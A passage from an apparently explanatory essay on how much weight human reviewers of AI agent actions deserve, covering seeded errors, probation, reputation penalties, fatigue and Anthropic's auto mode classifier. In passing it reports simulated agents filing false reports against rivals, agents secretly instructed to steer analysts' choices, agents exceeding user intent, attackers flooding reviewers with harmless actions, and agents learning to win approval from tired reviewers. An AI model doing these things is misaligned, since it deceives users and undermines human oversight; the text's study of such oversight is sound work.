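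This rule misjudges a 70% or 30% reviewer about 3.3% of the time and needs nine errors on average. A fixed-length test needs 19 to be as reliable. Collecting nine errors takes less than two weeks with seeding and about nine months at the natural rate. The employer has to choose the stopping points in advance. If it checks an ordinary test every week and stops when it likes the result, it will be wrong much more often than the test's stated error rate suggests.

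Pooling reviewers' records also saves time. Between them, 20 reviewers see one harmful action every working day, so if the company can establish the truth about each one, it can estimate the team's average catch rate to within 10 points in about four months without planting any harmful actions. That average can't show which reviewers should have more weight, but it can provide a prior for those with short records.

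Pooling reviewers' results on seeded errors can also show whether unequal weights are worth pursuing. If 20 reviewers each judge ten seeded errors and all have a true catch rate of 70%, the number of errors each catches should have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A standard deviation as high as 2.0 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, and would suggest that the reviewers' true catch rates differ, typically by about 15 percentage points from the average. The company would have evidence that reviewers differ well before it could say with confidence which ones were better.

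*Near-misses* are another possible source of evidence. These are real actions that could have done harm but didn't, such as deleting a folder that happened to have a backup. If one action in 100 is a near-miss, a reviewer sees one every two days and judges 81 in about eight months. Near-misses come from the agent's actual work, and counting them doesn't change what the reviewer sees. But someone has to find and label them, and people may disagree about which actions qualify. Most of Yan's participants, for example, approved the unrequested call to the airport.

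Skill at catching near-misses may not carry over to rarer and worse errors, and could even make reviewers more likely to miss them. University of Southampton's *visual search and the prevalence effect* reports that when people look for two kinds of target, they regularly detect the common one, but this makes them worse at detecting the rare one. Its example is airport screeners, who often find bottles and very rarely find explosives. An employer that relied on near-misses to measure reviewers would need to check, across the whole team, whether the people who catch them also catch more of the dangerous seeded errors.

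### Whether seeded errors resemble the errors that matter

Seeded errors may help reviewers notice only errors that resemble them. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 baggage experiments, making one kind of tool common helped people find another, rarer tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that was in 1%. If every seeded error is a deletion, reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but still miss an agent that copies customer records to the wrong place.

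Seeded errors can also be too obvious. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat sat oddly among the other objects or because no attacker would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

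Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find. For example, if screeners caught every unrealistic image, the airport's 88% average would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do better on a certification test. Artificial images may also teach screeners to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

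Reviewers could spot a seeded action even more easily when they oversee a coding agent. The developer reviewing the action knows what task she set, so a command unrelated to it will stand out. Airports have a similar constraint, because they can replace the whole X-ray image with a prepared one only where the screener can't see the actual bag. To be convincing, a seeded action has to fit the task, the files and the agent's previous steps, which probably means writing it for that session.

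Some harm is also invisible in the approval prompt, and people who write seeded errors may leave out such cases because reviewers couldn't fairly be expected to catch them. If one in ten real harmful actions is invisible in the prompt and none of the seeded errors are, a reviewer who catches 78% of the seeded errors catches only about 70% of the real harmful actions. Leaving these cases out is reasonable for comparing reviewers, but the company shouldn't use the resulting score to estimate how much harm gets through.

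Real mistakes probably make the best seeded errors. Evans and colleagues' study included some mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal one or two years before the diagnosis, although the cancer was visible in retrospect. A company could likewise adapt harmful actions that its own reviewers once approved. At the running example's rates, a team of 20 would add about 75 of these a year if every one came to light, but the collection would leave out kinds of harm that nobody has noticed yet.

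## How much influence a new reviewer should start with

A company that takes on a reviewer has to decide how much her first verdict counts before it has any evidence about her. If it gives her full sign-off, an untested person decides a whole queue of cases. Giving her no cases avoids that risk, but she never builds the record she needs to earn influence.

Software that allocates cases can create this second problem without anyone intending it. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) found that when one version of their system had no past decisions from an expert, it decided nearly 99% of cases itself, which they consider the safe choice. The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns whether an expert was right only on the cases it passes to her, so if it rarely passes her any, it can't detect that she has improved.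 Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally just to gather evidence.

The risk of giving a new reviewer full sign-off depends mainly on how quickly the company can recognise a weak one. Telling a 30% catch rate from a 70% one takes about nine harmful actions. With one seeded error a day, that takes nine working days. In that time, a 30% reviewer would let through about 0.18 more real harmful actions than a typical reviewer, or one extra for every five or six weak newcomers. Without seeding, it takes 180 working days, and each weak newcomer would let through 3.6 more than a typical reviewer.

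### Starting from the team's average

The simplest approach is to treat a newcomer as an average member of the team until her own results show otherwise. The usual tool is the *Beta distribution*, which describes how likely each possible catch rate is. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, act like counts of catches and misses, and the estimated catch rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). If the team averages 70% and the employer treats that average as worth ten observations, it sets *α* to 7 and *β* to 3. Each real catch then adds 1 to *α*, and each miss adds 1 to *β*.

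A new reviewer who catches her first three harmful actions moves from 70% to 10/13, or 77%. If she misses all three, she falls to 7/13, or 54%. If she catches all of her first 30, she reaches 37/40, or about 93%, because her record now has three times the weight of the prior.

The prior's strength determines how fast she can rise or fall:

| Prior worth | After 3 catches out of 3 | After 3 misses out of 3 | After 30 catches out of 30 | Catches in a row needed to reach 85% |
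|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 observations | 83% | 40% | 96% | 4 |
| 10 observations | 77% | 54% | 93% | 10 |
| 40 observations | 72% | 65% | 83% | 40 |

If the company promotes reviewers at an estimated catch rate of 85%, halfway between 70% and 100%, a newcomer who catches every harmful action needs to see as many as the prior is worth. A newcomer who catches 90% needs to see about three times as many. With a prior worth ten harmful actions, that is 30, which takes six weeks with one seeded error a day and nearly two and a half years without seeding.

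The strength of the prior reflects an assumption about how much reviewers differ, so an employer shouldn't choose a strong one merely out of caution. A prior worth ten implies that catch rates typically differ from the average by about 14 percentage points. A prior worth four implies 20 points, and one worth 40 implies 7. If the team's catch rates on seeded errors typically differ from the average by 15 points, the prior should be worth about eight.

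The false-alarm rate needs its own prior, but this prior hardly affects how quickly the newcomer's influence adjusts. She judges nearly 50 harmless actions a day, so by the third day her own record outweighs a prior worth 100 such judgments.

The team's average may also be too generous. If weak reviewers have already left, those who remain are better than the typical recruit, so earlier recruits' performance in their first months is a fairer starting point. An employer could also adjust the starting point for each person's background. Tailor and colleagues suggest describing a new expert simply, by years in practice and certifications. There is little support for this in the bail court findings, where neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were better.

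Only recruits' average catch and false-alarm rates matter for a new reviewer's first verdict, however much recruits differ from each other. If recruits catch 70% of harmful actions on average and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, a rejection from an unknown recruit multiplies the odds of harm by 14, the same as a typical reviewer's rejection. Any reason to start her with less influence must therefore come from her later verdicts. A weak recruit will be weak on every action in her queue until somebody notices, and when a test takes only two weeks, the company loses little by waiting for the result.

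### Letting old evidence fade

Records also go out of date. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules by which AI agents could decide together what enters a shared knowledge base. The scoring comes from the Beta Reputation System, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. While an agent is inactive, both of its numbers shrink by the same factor:

*α* after the absence = *α* × e^(−*δt*)

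*β* after the absence = *β* × e^(−*δt*)

Here *t* is the time since the agent was last active and *δ* is the rate of decay. The ratio between the numbers stays the same, so the estimate doesn't change, but their total falls, which makes the estimate less certain.

The reviewer with 30 catches out of 30 has the numbers 37 and 3. Johnson's simulation uses a decay rate of 0.01 per round, so after 100 rounds away, her numbers fall to 13.6 and 1.1. Her estimate is still about 93%, but its standard deviation has grown from 4 percentage points to 7. If she then misses three harmful actions, her estimate falls to 77%, compared with 86% without the decay.

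Johnson says that agents must therefore keep participating to keep high influence. But the protocol calculates voting weight partly from the estimate, without using its uncertainty, so this part of an agent's weight does not fall, however long the agent is absent. An employer who wants a strong reviewer's weight to fall while she is away can discount only her own results, not the prior. Her 30 catches would then count as 11, and her estimate would fall towards the team average, to 86%.

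### Four ways to build a first record

An *entrance test* gives the newcomer a record before she starts real work. Tailor and colleagues imagine a radiologist making a few "warm-up" diagnoses on historical cases before her shift. A test with 30 harmful actions might take only a day or two. But people may do better in tests than at work, as Evans and colleagues' radiologists did, so the employer should compare a newcomer's score with established reviewers' scores on the same test. If colleagues who catch 70% of harmful actions at work average 88% on the test, her score of 27 out of 30 (90%) suggests she is about average.

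In *shadow review*, a new reviewer judges real actions and the company records her verdicts, but only a colleague's verdicts count. Her mistakes put nobody at risk, and the company can measure her on the actual job. However, it has to pay two people to review the same actions. She may also read less carefully because nothing depends on her verdicts, or reject more freely because her rejections interrupt no one. If she rejects an action that her colleague approved, the company records her warning but lets the action proceed.

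*Paired review* uses that warning by letting either person stop the action. Suppose the newcomer is weak, rejecting 30% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, and her partner is typical. If they err independently, the pair catches 79% of harmful actions, compared with 70% for the partner alone, but also stops 12 harmless actions a day instead of two or three. Even a weak newcomer adds some protection, provided her partner doesn't read less carefully as a result.

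The partners should also keep their verdicts hidden from each other until both have decided, or the newcomer may follow her senior colleague. In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes mattered more than any other mechanism tested. Without it, the share of accepted items that were good fell from 82.6% to 74.4%. But Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to copy the voter with the highest reputation, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in people.

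The company can avoid paying two people by starting the newcomer on a *low-stakes queue*, where she has full sign-off over actions that are easy to undo. Community Notes similarly lets new contributors rate notes before they can write any. The newcomer's record will mostly show how well she spots mild errors, which may not predict how well she spots severe ones. Someone also has to sort the actions by risk, and a dangerous command can look routine.

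These routes are easier to combine once the company separates the power to reject from the power to approve. A newcomer's needless rejections show up within days and do little harm if they only send the action to a colleague, but her mistaken approvals may stay hidden for years. The company could let her reject actions from her first day but require a second approval for dangerous actions until it has measured her catch rate with seeded errors.

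### Tiers in *Deliberative Curation*

Johnson's protocol turns probation into formal tiers:

| Tier | How an agent qualifies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, newcomer | Has fewer than a set number of interactions | Submit items, which get extra scrutiny, but not review items or dispute accepted ones |
| 1, established | Has enough interactions and a high enough score | Review items with standard voting weight |
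| 2, trusted | Has a higher score still | Dispute accepted items and sit on the panels that settle disputes |

Every agent starts with *α* and *β* at 1, which gives an estimate of 50%. Three good results raise it to 80%, and three bad ones lower it to 20%. A prior this weak would let a lucky beginner rise quickly, so the minimum number of interactions is an important safeguard. The protocol also fixes a newcomer's voting weight at the minimum, although it isn't clear where an agent that can't review would vote.

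An agent's score rises when others accept an item it submitted or when its vote matches the final decision. Newcomers can't review, so they can earn promotion only through their submissions, which assumes that good contributors make good reviewers. A person hired only to approve or reject an agent's actions submits nothing comparable, so a company that copied the tiers would need another way to promote her from the lowest one.

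The reviewers in this protocol are AI agents, and Johnson evaluated it with 100 simulated agents that followed scripts, so the tiers are untested on people. Even for agents, the evidence is indirect. Turning off reputation weighting lowered the share of accepted items that were good from 82.6% to 79.4%, and from 80.7% to 73.8% when only a quarter of the agents were honest. But Johnson did not turn off the tiers separately, and no newcomers joined the established group during the simulation.

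Johnson also ran the protocol on 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 Community Notes. Its verdicts matched the platform's on 98.9% of notes, while a simple majority vote matched on 99.1%. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched on 99.5% and majority vote on 98.0%, but that is a difference of three notes out of 198. The raters had never worked under the tiers, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to them.

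### When identities are cheap

Probation can also stop people from escaping a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) makes this argument about online communities where anyone can drop one name and register another. If the community treats newcomers well, someone who cheats can return as a newcomer, so the prospect of a bad reputation no longer deters cheating.

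In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large population repeatedly meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that when people can change identities freely and occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation than this one.

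The same problem arises if newcomers start with an estimated catch rate of 70%. A reviewer whose estimate has fallen to 54% after three early misses can gain 16 points by registering again. To remove the incentive to re-register, the company has to start everyone at or below the lowest standing anyone would want to escape.

Under this policy, honest newcomers' verdicts don't count at first, although they have done nothing wrong, and the company loses the use of their judgement. If a team of 20 replaces five people a year and doesn't count each newcomer's verdicts for two months, it loses 10 of its 240 reviewer-months, or about 4%. On a crowdsourcing site where most people stay for only a few weeks, nearly everyone would be on probation.

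Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to distrusting newcomers until they earn a reputation. A community can charge an entry fee, which lets it trust newcomers at once but keeps out people for whom membership isn't worth the price. It can also give each person a single free identity that they can't replace. An employer already has something close to this because it knows who its staff are, so the argument for starting newcomers with little influence hardly applies to staff. It applies much more to anonymous crowd workers and AI reviewers.

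Johnson's protocol gives each new identity the minimum voting weight, but an attacker can combine the votes of many identities. If the minimum were 0.05, 16 new identities would match a trusted agent with a weight of 0.8. Johnson acknowledges that creating thousands of agents costs almost nothing and that a waiting period won't stop a patient attacker. Suggested remedies include limits on how fast new identities can register and a registration cost for whoever operates them.

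### Inferring skill from a few decisions

An employer that knows who its reviewers are can try to learn each newcomer's strengths from a few decisions. Earlier systems for learning to defer needed training data from the specific people who would review cases, so adding a doctor to the staff meant training a new system. Tailor and colleagues introduced a version that works with experts who weren't in the training data.

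The system trains on a range of experts from the same population. For each new expert, it receives a *context set*, a small collection of cases with the right answers and the answers she gave. It uses these to estimate her chance of being right on the next case, then applies the usual deferral rule. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so an expert who performs poorly overall can still receive the kinds of cases she judges well.

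Tailor and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 decisions for the first two and 140 for the third. They simulated the experts, making each one always right about certain kinds of image and right about the rest with a probability they varied. When the experts had very different strengths, the method clearly beat a system that treated every expert as average. Its advantage shrank as the experts became more alike.

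The version that decided nearly 99% of cases without a reviewer cannot interpret an empty context set, which is all a new reviewer has. Another version starts from a model of the average expert and adjusts it, so it treats a person with no record as average. A designer must therefore choose between giving a new reviewer no influence and giving them average influence.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced the number of expert decisions needed for training. They simulated ten experts who were each right about 80% of the time, and gave their system 100 decisions from each expert, or 86 when the images were of traffic signs. The system used these decisions to predict how each expert would judge the remaining images, and the predictions then served as training data. Half of the experts in the final test were new to the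 system.

| Images | Model alone | Deferring as if every expert were average | Deferring according to each expert's record (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Everyday photographs | 76.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

Treating every expert as average produced 9.5 of the 12.8 points gained on the photographs. This supports giving a newcomer average influence if the team is good, although Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a weak model so that the experts would have something to add. When the experts were weak, each right about only two of the ten kinds of photograph, treating them all as average cut accuracy to 11.8 points below the model's own. Two versions that used each expert's record limited the loss to 0.9 and 3.6 points, but a third, which started from the average expert and adjusted to the record, lost 12.3.

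The method also needs experts who are consistently right or consistently wrong about each kind of case. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate damage. A real reviewer may well be inconsistent, catching a bad command one day and missing a similar one a few days later.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) measures the AI model's uncertainty about each case and uses a small assessment of each expert to choose who should judge the ambiguous ones, without training a deferral model. This method matched or beat trained systems with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. The paper leaves experts with no assessment for future work.

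All these methods can fail if a newcomer's strengths differ from those of the people in the training data. In 2026, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traced this failure to systems that learn rules about particular categories, such as which experts to trust on one type of lesion. Its alternative estimates an expert's skill in each category from a few examples. It then gives the routing rule only the expert's skill in the model's predicted category and the model's confidence, without identifying the category. This improved results for unfamiliar experts on medical images and on photographs labelled by real people, whose labels are better evidence than those of simulated experts.

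A newcomer's context set would have to include seeded errors, so an employer can't just use her latest 50 verdicts. In the running example, only about one in 20 such sets would contain a harmful action, so the system would learn about her false alarms but almost nothing about her catch rate.

### When the AI model changes

A reviewer's catch rate measures how well she spots a particular agent's errors. If the company gives the agent a new model, the errors may become rarer, subtler or just different, and her record may no longer predict how well she will spot them.

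Mou and colleagues instead assume that the task stays the same while the expert's accuracy varies, as when a radiologist tires during a shift. In one test, they replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. Allowing for changes in accuracy raised the system's results by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over standard deferral, though the last gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from patterns the system had learned in advance, such as a decline late in the session. Feedback on recent answers became more useful when a simulated expert departed from her usual pattern. A new AI model could make every reviewer depart from their usual pattern at once, with no earlier pattern for the system to learn from.

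Treating everyone as a complete newcomer would still waste information, because someone who reads one agent's commands carefully will probably read another's carefully too. The company could instead count old results at a fraction of their value. At a quarter, 30 catches out of 30 would count as 7.5 out of 7.5, and the reviewer's estimated catch rate would fall from 93% to 83%. The company can choose the fraction by checking whether the reviewers who were best at spotting the old model's errors are also best at spotting the new one's.

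The first step is to re-estimate the team's average catch rate. If the new model's errors are harder to spot, everyone's catch rate may fall, and a prior of 70% will be too high for all of them. If 20 reviewers each judge one seeded error a day, drawn from the new model's mistakes, they produce 100 verdicts in a five-day week, enough to estimate the new average to within about nine percentage points.

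Seeding matters much more when the model changes often. If the company replaces the model every three months, each reviewer sees only about three real harmful actions before the next change. If each change fully resets her estimate to a prior of 70% that counts as ten observations, then without seeding her estimate would stay between 54% and 77% until the next reset, however good or bad she was.

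## When a reviewer's influence should be reduced or withdrawn

The typical reviewer in the running example lets a harmful action through about once every 67 working days. A company that dismissed reviewers after one harmful approval would lose most of them within four months, and their replacements would probably be no better. Every reviewer will get some verdicts wrong, so the employer has to decide how much those errors should reduce a reviewer's influence, and whether they come from her judgement, her workload or the kind of decision she is making.

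### Penalties for a mixed record

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, compared several penalties in simulations where AI agents competed to sell products on social media, win users for a chatbot or catch fish from a shared lake. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the accused agent. Half of the agents were bad actors, either trained on harmful material from unrelated fields, such as bad medical advice, or told to win at all costs. When every report led to removal, the agents trained on harmful material filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three settings, well-behaved agents were then removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

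One remedy was to have a small language model check each report, and to remove the reporter if the report was false. This punishes an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of lies. Ye and Steinhardt's *RepVote* gives each agent a reputation instead:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed, and *f* is the number it rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. Reports from agents with low reputations add little to the case against the accused, so the system eventually ignores an agent that keeps lying.

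RepVote's weakness is that it weighs true and false reports equally, so an agent's reputation settles at the share of its reports that are true. An agent that files one true report for every two false ones can keep a reputation of about one third indefinitely, and its reports still count half as much as a newcomer's. Counting each false report three times lowers that level, but the reputation still settles. Ye and Steinhardt's final version, EscRepVote, also gives each false report more weight than the last. If the first counts as three, the second counts as six and the third as nine.

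| Right and wrong reports | Reputation with equal credit | Each wrong report counts three times | Penalty also grows each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 52% | 28% | 7% |
| 100 and 100 | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 95 and 5 | 94% | 86% | 68% |
| 950 and 50 | 95% | 86% | 20% |

Ye and Steinhardt tested five mechanisms in 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them and beat RepVote in 10. Removing false reporters outright worked best in several combinations where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system, but in one combination it did worse than chance. Under EscRepVote, a false report reduces the reporting agent's future influence but never removes the agent. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice when a designer can't tell in advance whether errors will be deliberate.

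The last row of the table shows why growing penalties are risky to use on people. A reporter who is right 95% of the time loses most of its standing if it stays long enough, which simulations of 15 rounds could hardly reveal. The typical reviewer would fare worse, because her 30% miss rate would reduce her reputation to about 9% after 50 working days if her employer scored her on one seeded error a day. Growing penalties suit lying or obvious carelessness, such as approving a long script within a second of seeing it. For honest errors, an employer should use an ordinary average and discount old results, or look only at recent ones, as Community Notes does when it withdraws a person's right to write notes.

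### Reviewers who get tired

A reviewer's catch rate may fall because she has too much to review. Sending her fewer cases might then solve the problem, whereas lowering her weight would mistake it for a lack of skill.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models fatigue with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, her capacity. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and one in five after 65. An AI guard scores each action for risk and decides which ones to send her. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends her too few, and tires her before the dangerous ones arrive if it sends too many.

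| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The study assumed its fatigue curve instead of measuring fatigue in real reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that the peak in safety follows directly from this assumption. The paper's author labelled the 125 actions, two thirds of which counted as dangerous. Three AI personas then labelled them again as stand-ins for human reviewers, and agreed with each other only moderately. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a real review queue, but the argument for limiting a reviewer's load doesn't depend on them.

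In this model, extra reviews do damage only when they come before a dangerous action, so adding harmless actions could not reduce safety if the reviewer saw the riskiest ones first. A team that reviews finished work in batches could use this order, but it is hard to reorder requests from an agent that is waiting for permission.

An attacker can use the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

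Some workloads are too large for adjusting reviewers' weights to help. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic studied its own staff and estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her agents produce.

### How Anthropic moved approvals to a classifier

Over 2026, Anthropic went beyond adjusting individual reviewers' influence by making auto mode the normal way to use Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. At the time, auto mode was a research preview for Team plan users, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments.

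On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode the following week (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default in recent versions no longer depends on the plan. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the next week. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

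By August, users were approving 97% of prompts. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 99.9%. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People evidently push back when the agent asks about something they have a view on, although many of those rejections were presumably about how to do the task rather than about danger.

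Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands.

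| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If both had a veto, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but they caught only six. The commands the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too.

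At these rates, a human veto in the running example would stop only one more harmful action in about 175,000 actions reviewed, which is 14 years' work for one reviewer. If she also rejected 3% of harmless actions, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in general, she would stop more than 5,000 of them in that time. A typical reviewer, with a 70% catch rate and independent errors, would stop an extra harmful action about once a year. The case for removing the human therefore depends on how poor her review is.

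The testers also got worse during a session. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The fatigue model assumes this kind of decline, but it starts with a perfect reviewer, while fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Breaks and shorter queues might have prevented the fall to 5%, but they couldn't have made these testers good reviewers.

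### How far the experiment carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It says that customers on its business plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Independent replication would therefore be useful, though the gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain.

A more serious limit is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. A developer who sees a strange command in her own repository also knows what the repository contains and what she asked for. By comparison, Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond an assigned task. Their experiment contained far more bad actions, so the two figures are compatible, but they show how much a catch rate depends on the conditions.

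Each tester also saw only one planted command. The 1,053 verdicts estimate the group's average to within about two percentage points, but they contain almost no information about individuals. The 143 people who rejected the command might include a small group of excellent reviewers, or might be ordinary people who happened to be paying attention, so an employer couldn't use the study to decide who should keep their sign-off.

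Anthropic offers two other comparisons, both weaker than the experiment. In May and June, its researchers examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In the other, an outside company attacked Claude with hidden instructions and never succeeded while auto mode was on. But even without the classifier, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so it had almost nothing to prevent.

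All these figures come from Claude Code. Requests and risks differ in the other Claude apps, so the results may not carry over to the October extension.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier could catch 89% of dangerous commands simply by blocking most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the best available figure, which is that the March version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees. In the running example, that would be about one needless block a week, compared with two or three a day from the typical reviewer. Each needless block does little harm because the agent usually responds by trying another route.

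Anthropic has since changed the classifier several times, giving it more context and stricter rules on sharing data. Those changes could have raised or lowered the false-alarm rate. One customer, Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistaken.

If the March false-alarm rate still held, the classifier's approval would lower the chance that an action is harmful from 0.1% to about 0.011%. Approval from a tester who catches 13.6% of harmful actions and rejects 3% of harmless ones would lower it only to 0.089%. Her rejection would be more informative, raising the chance from 0.1% to about 0.45%. An employer with reviewers like these has good reason to stop relying on their approvals, but less reason to ignore their objections.

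In the March results, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, give or take about ten percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

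A developer should have an advantage here because she knows what she meant. The testers lacked that advantage because they were judging a planted command in somebody else's project, so the experiment probably understates what a real user could add. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. In August, it still recommended "reviewing Claude's actions yourself" for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

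### What people lose when they stop reviewing

Anthropic's advice assumes that somebody will still be able to do that review well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI agents wears down the skills needed for oversight. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

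On this view, poor performance at permission prompts is a reason to change the conditions of review. A developer who has to approve dozens of similar commands while doing her own work has little chance of reading each one properly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving her attention for decisions that need judgement, letting her review related actions together, and scheduling breaks. They also suggest she do some of the underlying work without AI, so that she still understands what she is approving.

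Both positions call for removing most routine prompts, but they differ on what should happen to the reviewer afterwards. Anthropic's experiment compared the classifier with ordinary prompts, so it provides no evidence on whether people with better prompts, fewer interruptions and regular practice would do well enough to keep their sign-off. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the form of the request matters.

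The evidence for lost skill is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on studies of other kinds of automation, early work on AI and developers' own accounts. Inc. Russia reports that some of the 132 engineers and scientists in an Anthropic survey feared losing their ability to write and check code, which doesn't show that they had lost it. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish how quickly reviewers lose their skills or how much practice would preserve them.

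Reviewers can also lose influence without anyone taking it away. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to study an invented advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random, at four points in the analysis. The analysts used the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no effect. Even analysts who had already stated a different preference changed their minds in 60% of cases. These choices weren't errors, since both methods were reasonable, but the agent largely determined them even though the analysts had formal authority.

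Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a company trains its agent using reviewers' approvals as a sign of success, the agent could get better at winning approval from tired people, who are likely to accept whatever is fluent and easy to skim. A company that stops trusting a reviewer's late-afternoon verdicts should therefore also leave them out of the training data.

### Withdrawing authority from one person

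An employer needs the most evidence per person when it singles someone out. Planted errors can provide it, but a rule that works well as an entrance test may be too harsh for permanent monitoring. Suppose an employer plants one error a day and counts catches minus misses, passing the reviewer at +4 or failing her at −4, then starting a new round. Each round has only about a 3.3% chance of wrongly failing a reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors. But she would go through about 27 rounds a year, so she would have a nearly 60% chance of failing at least one.

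Moving the limits to +8 and −8 cuts her chance of wrongly failing in a year to about 1.4%. A reviewer who catches 30% would still fail, but after about 20 working days instead of nine or ten. In the extra time, she would let through only about 0.2 more harmful actions than a typical reviewer.

An employer could use both limits, taking a minor, reversible step at −4 and withdrawing her sign-off at −8. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the results to judge a reviewer's overall performance. Reviewers would have good reason to distrust a scheme presented as help with fatigue but later used to set their pay.

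Before choosing a remedy, the employer should check when the reviewer misses errors and in which kinds of actions. If she misses them mainly after her thirtieth review of the day, the employer should set a daily limit before reducing her authority. If she misses them only in database deletions, she can keep her authority to approve everything else. If she has been approving actions without reading them or helping someone get a harmful one through, the employer need not wait for a statistical test before reducing or withdrawing her authority.

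When a reviewer's influence is reduced, she should usually lose the power to approve actions before the power to reject them, since her rejections can still send actions to a colleague for a second look.

### Withdrawing one kind of decision, or all of them

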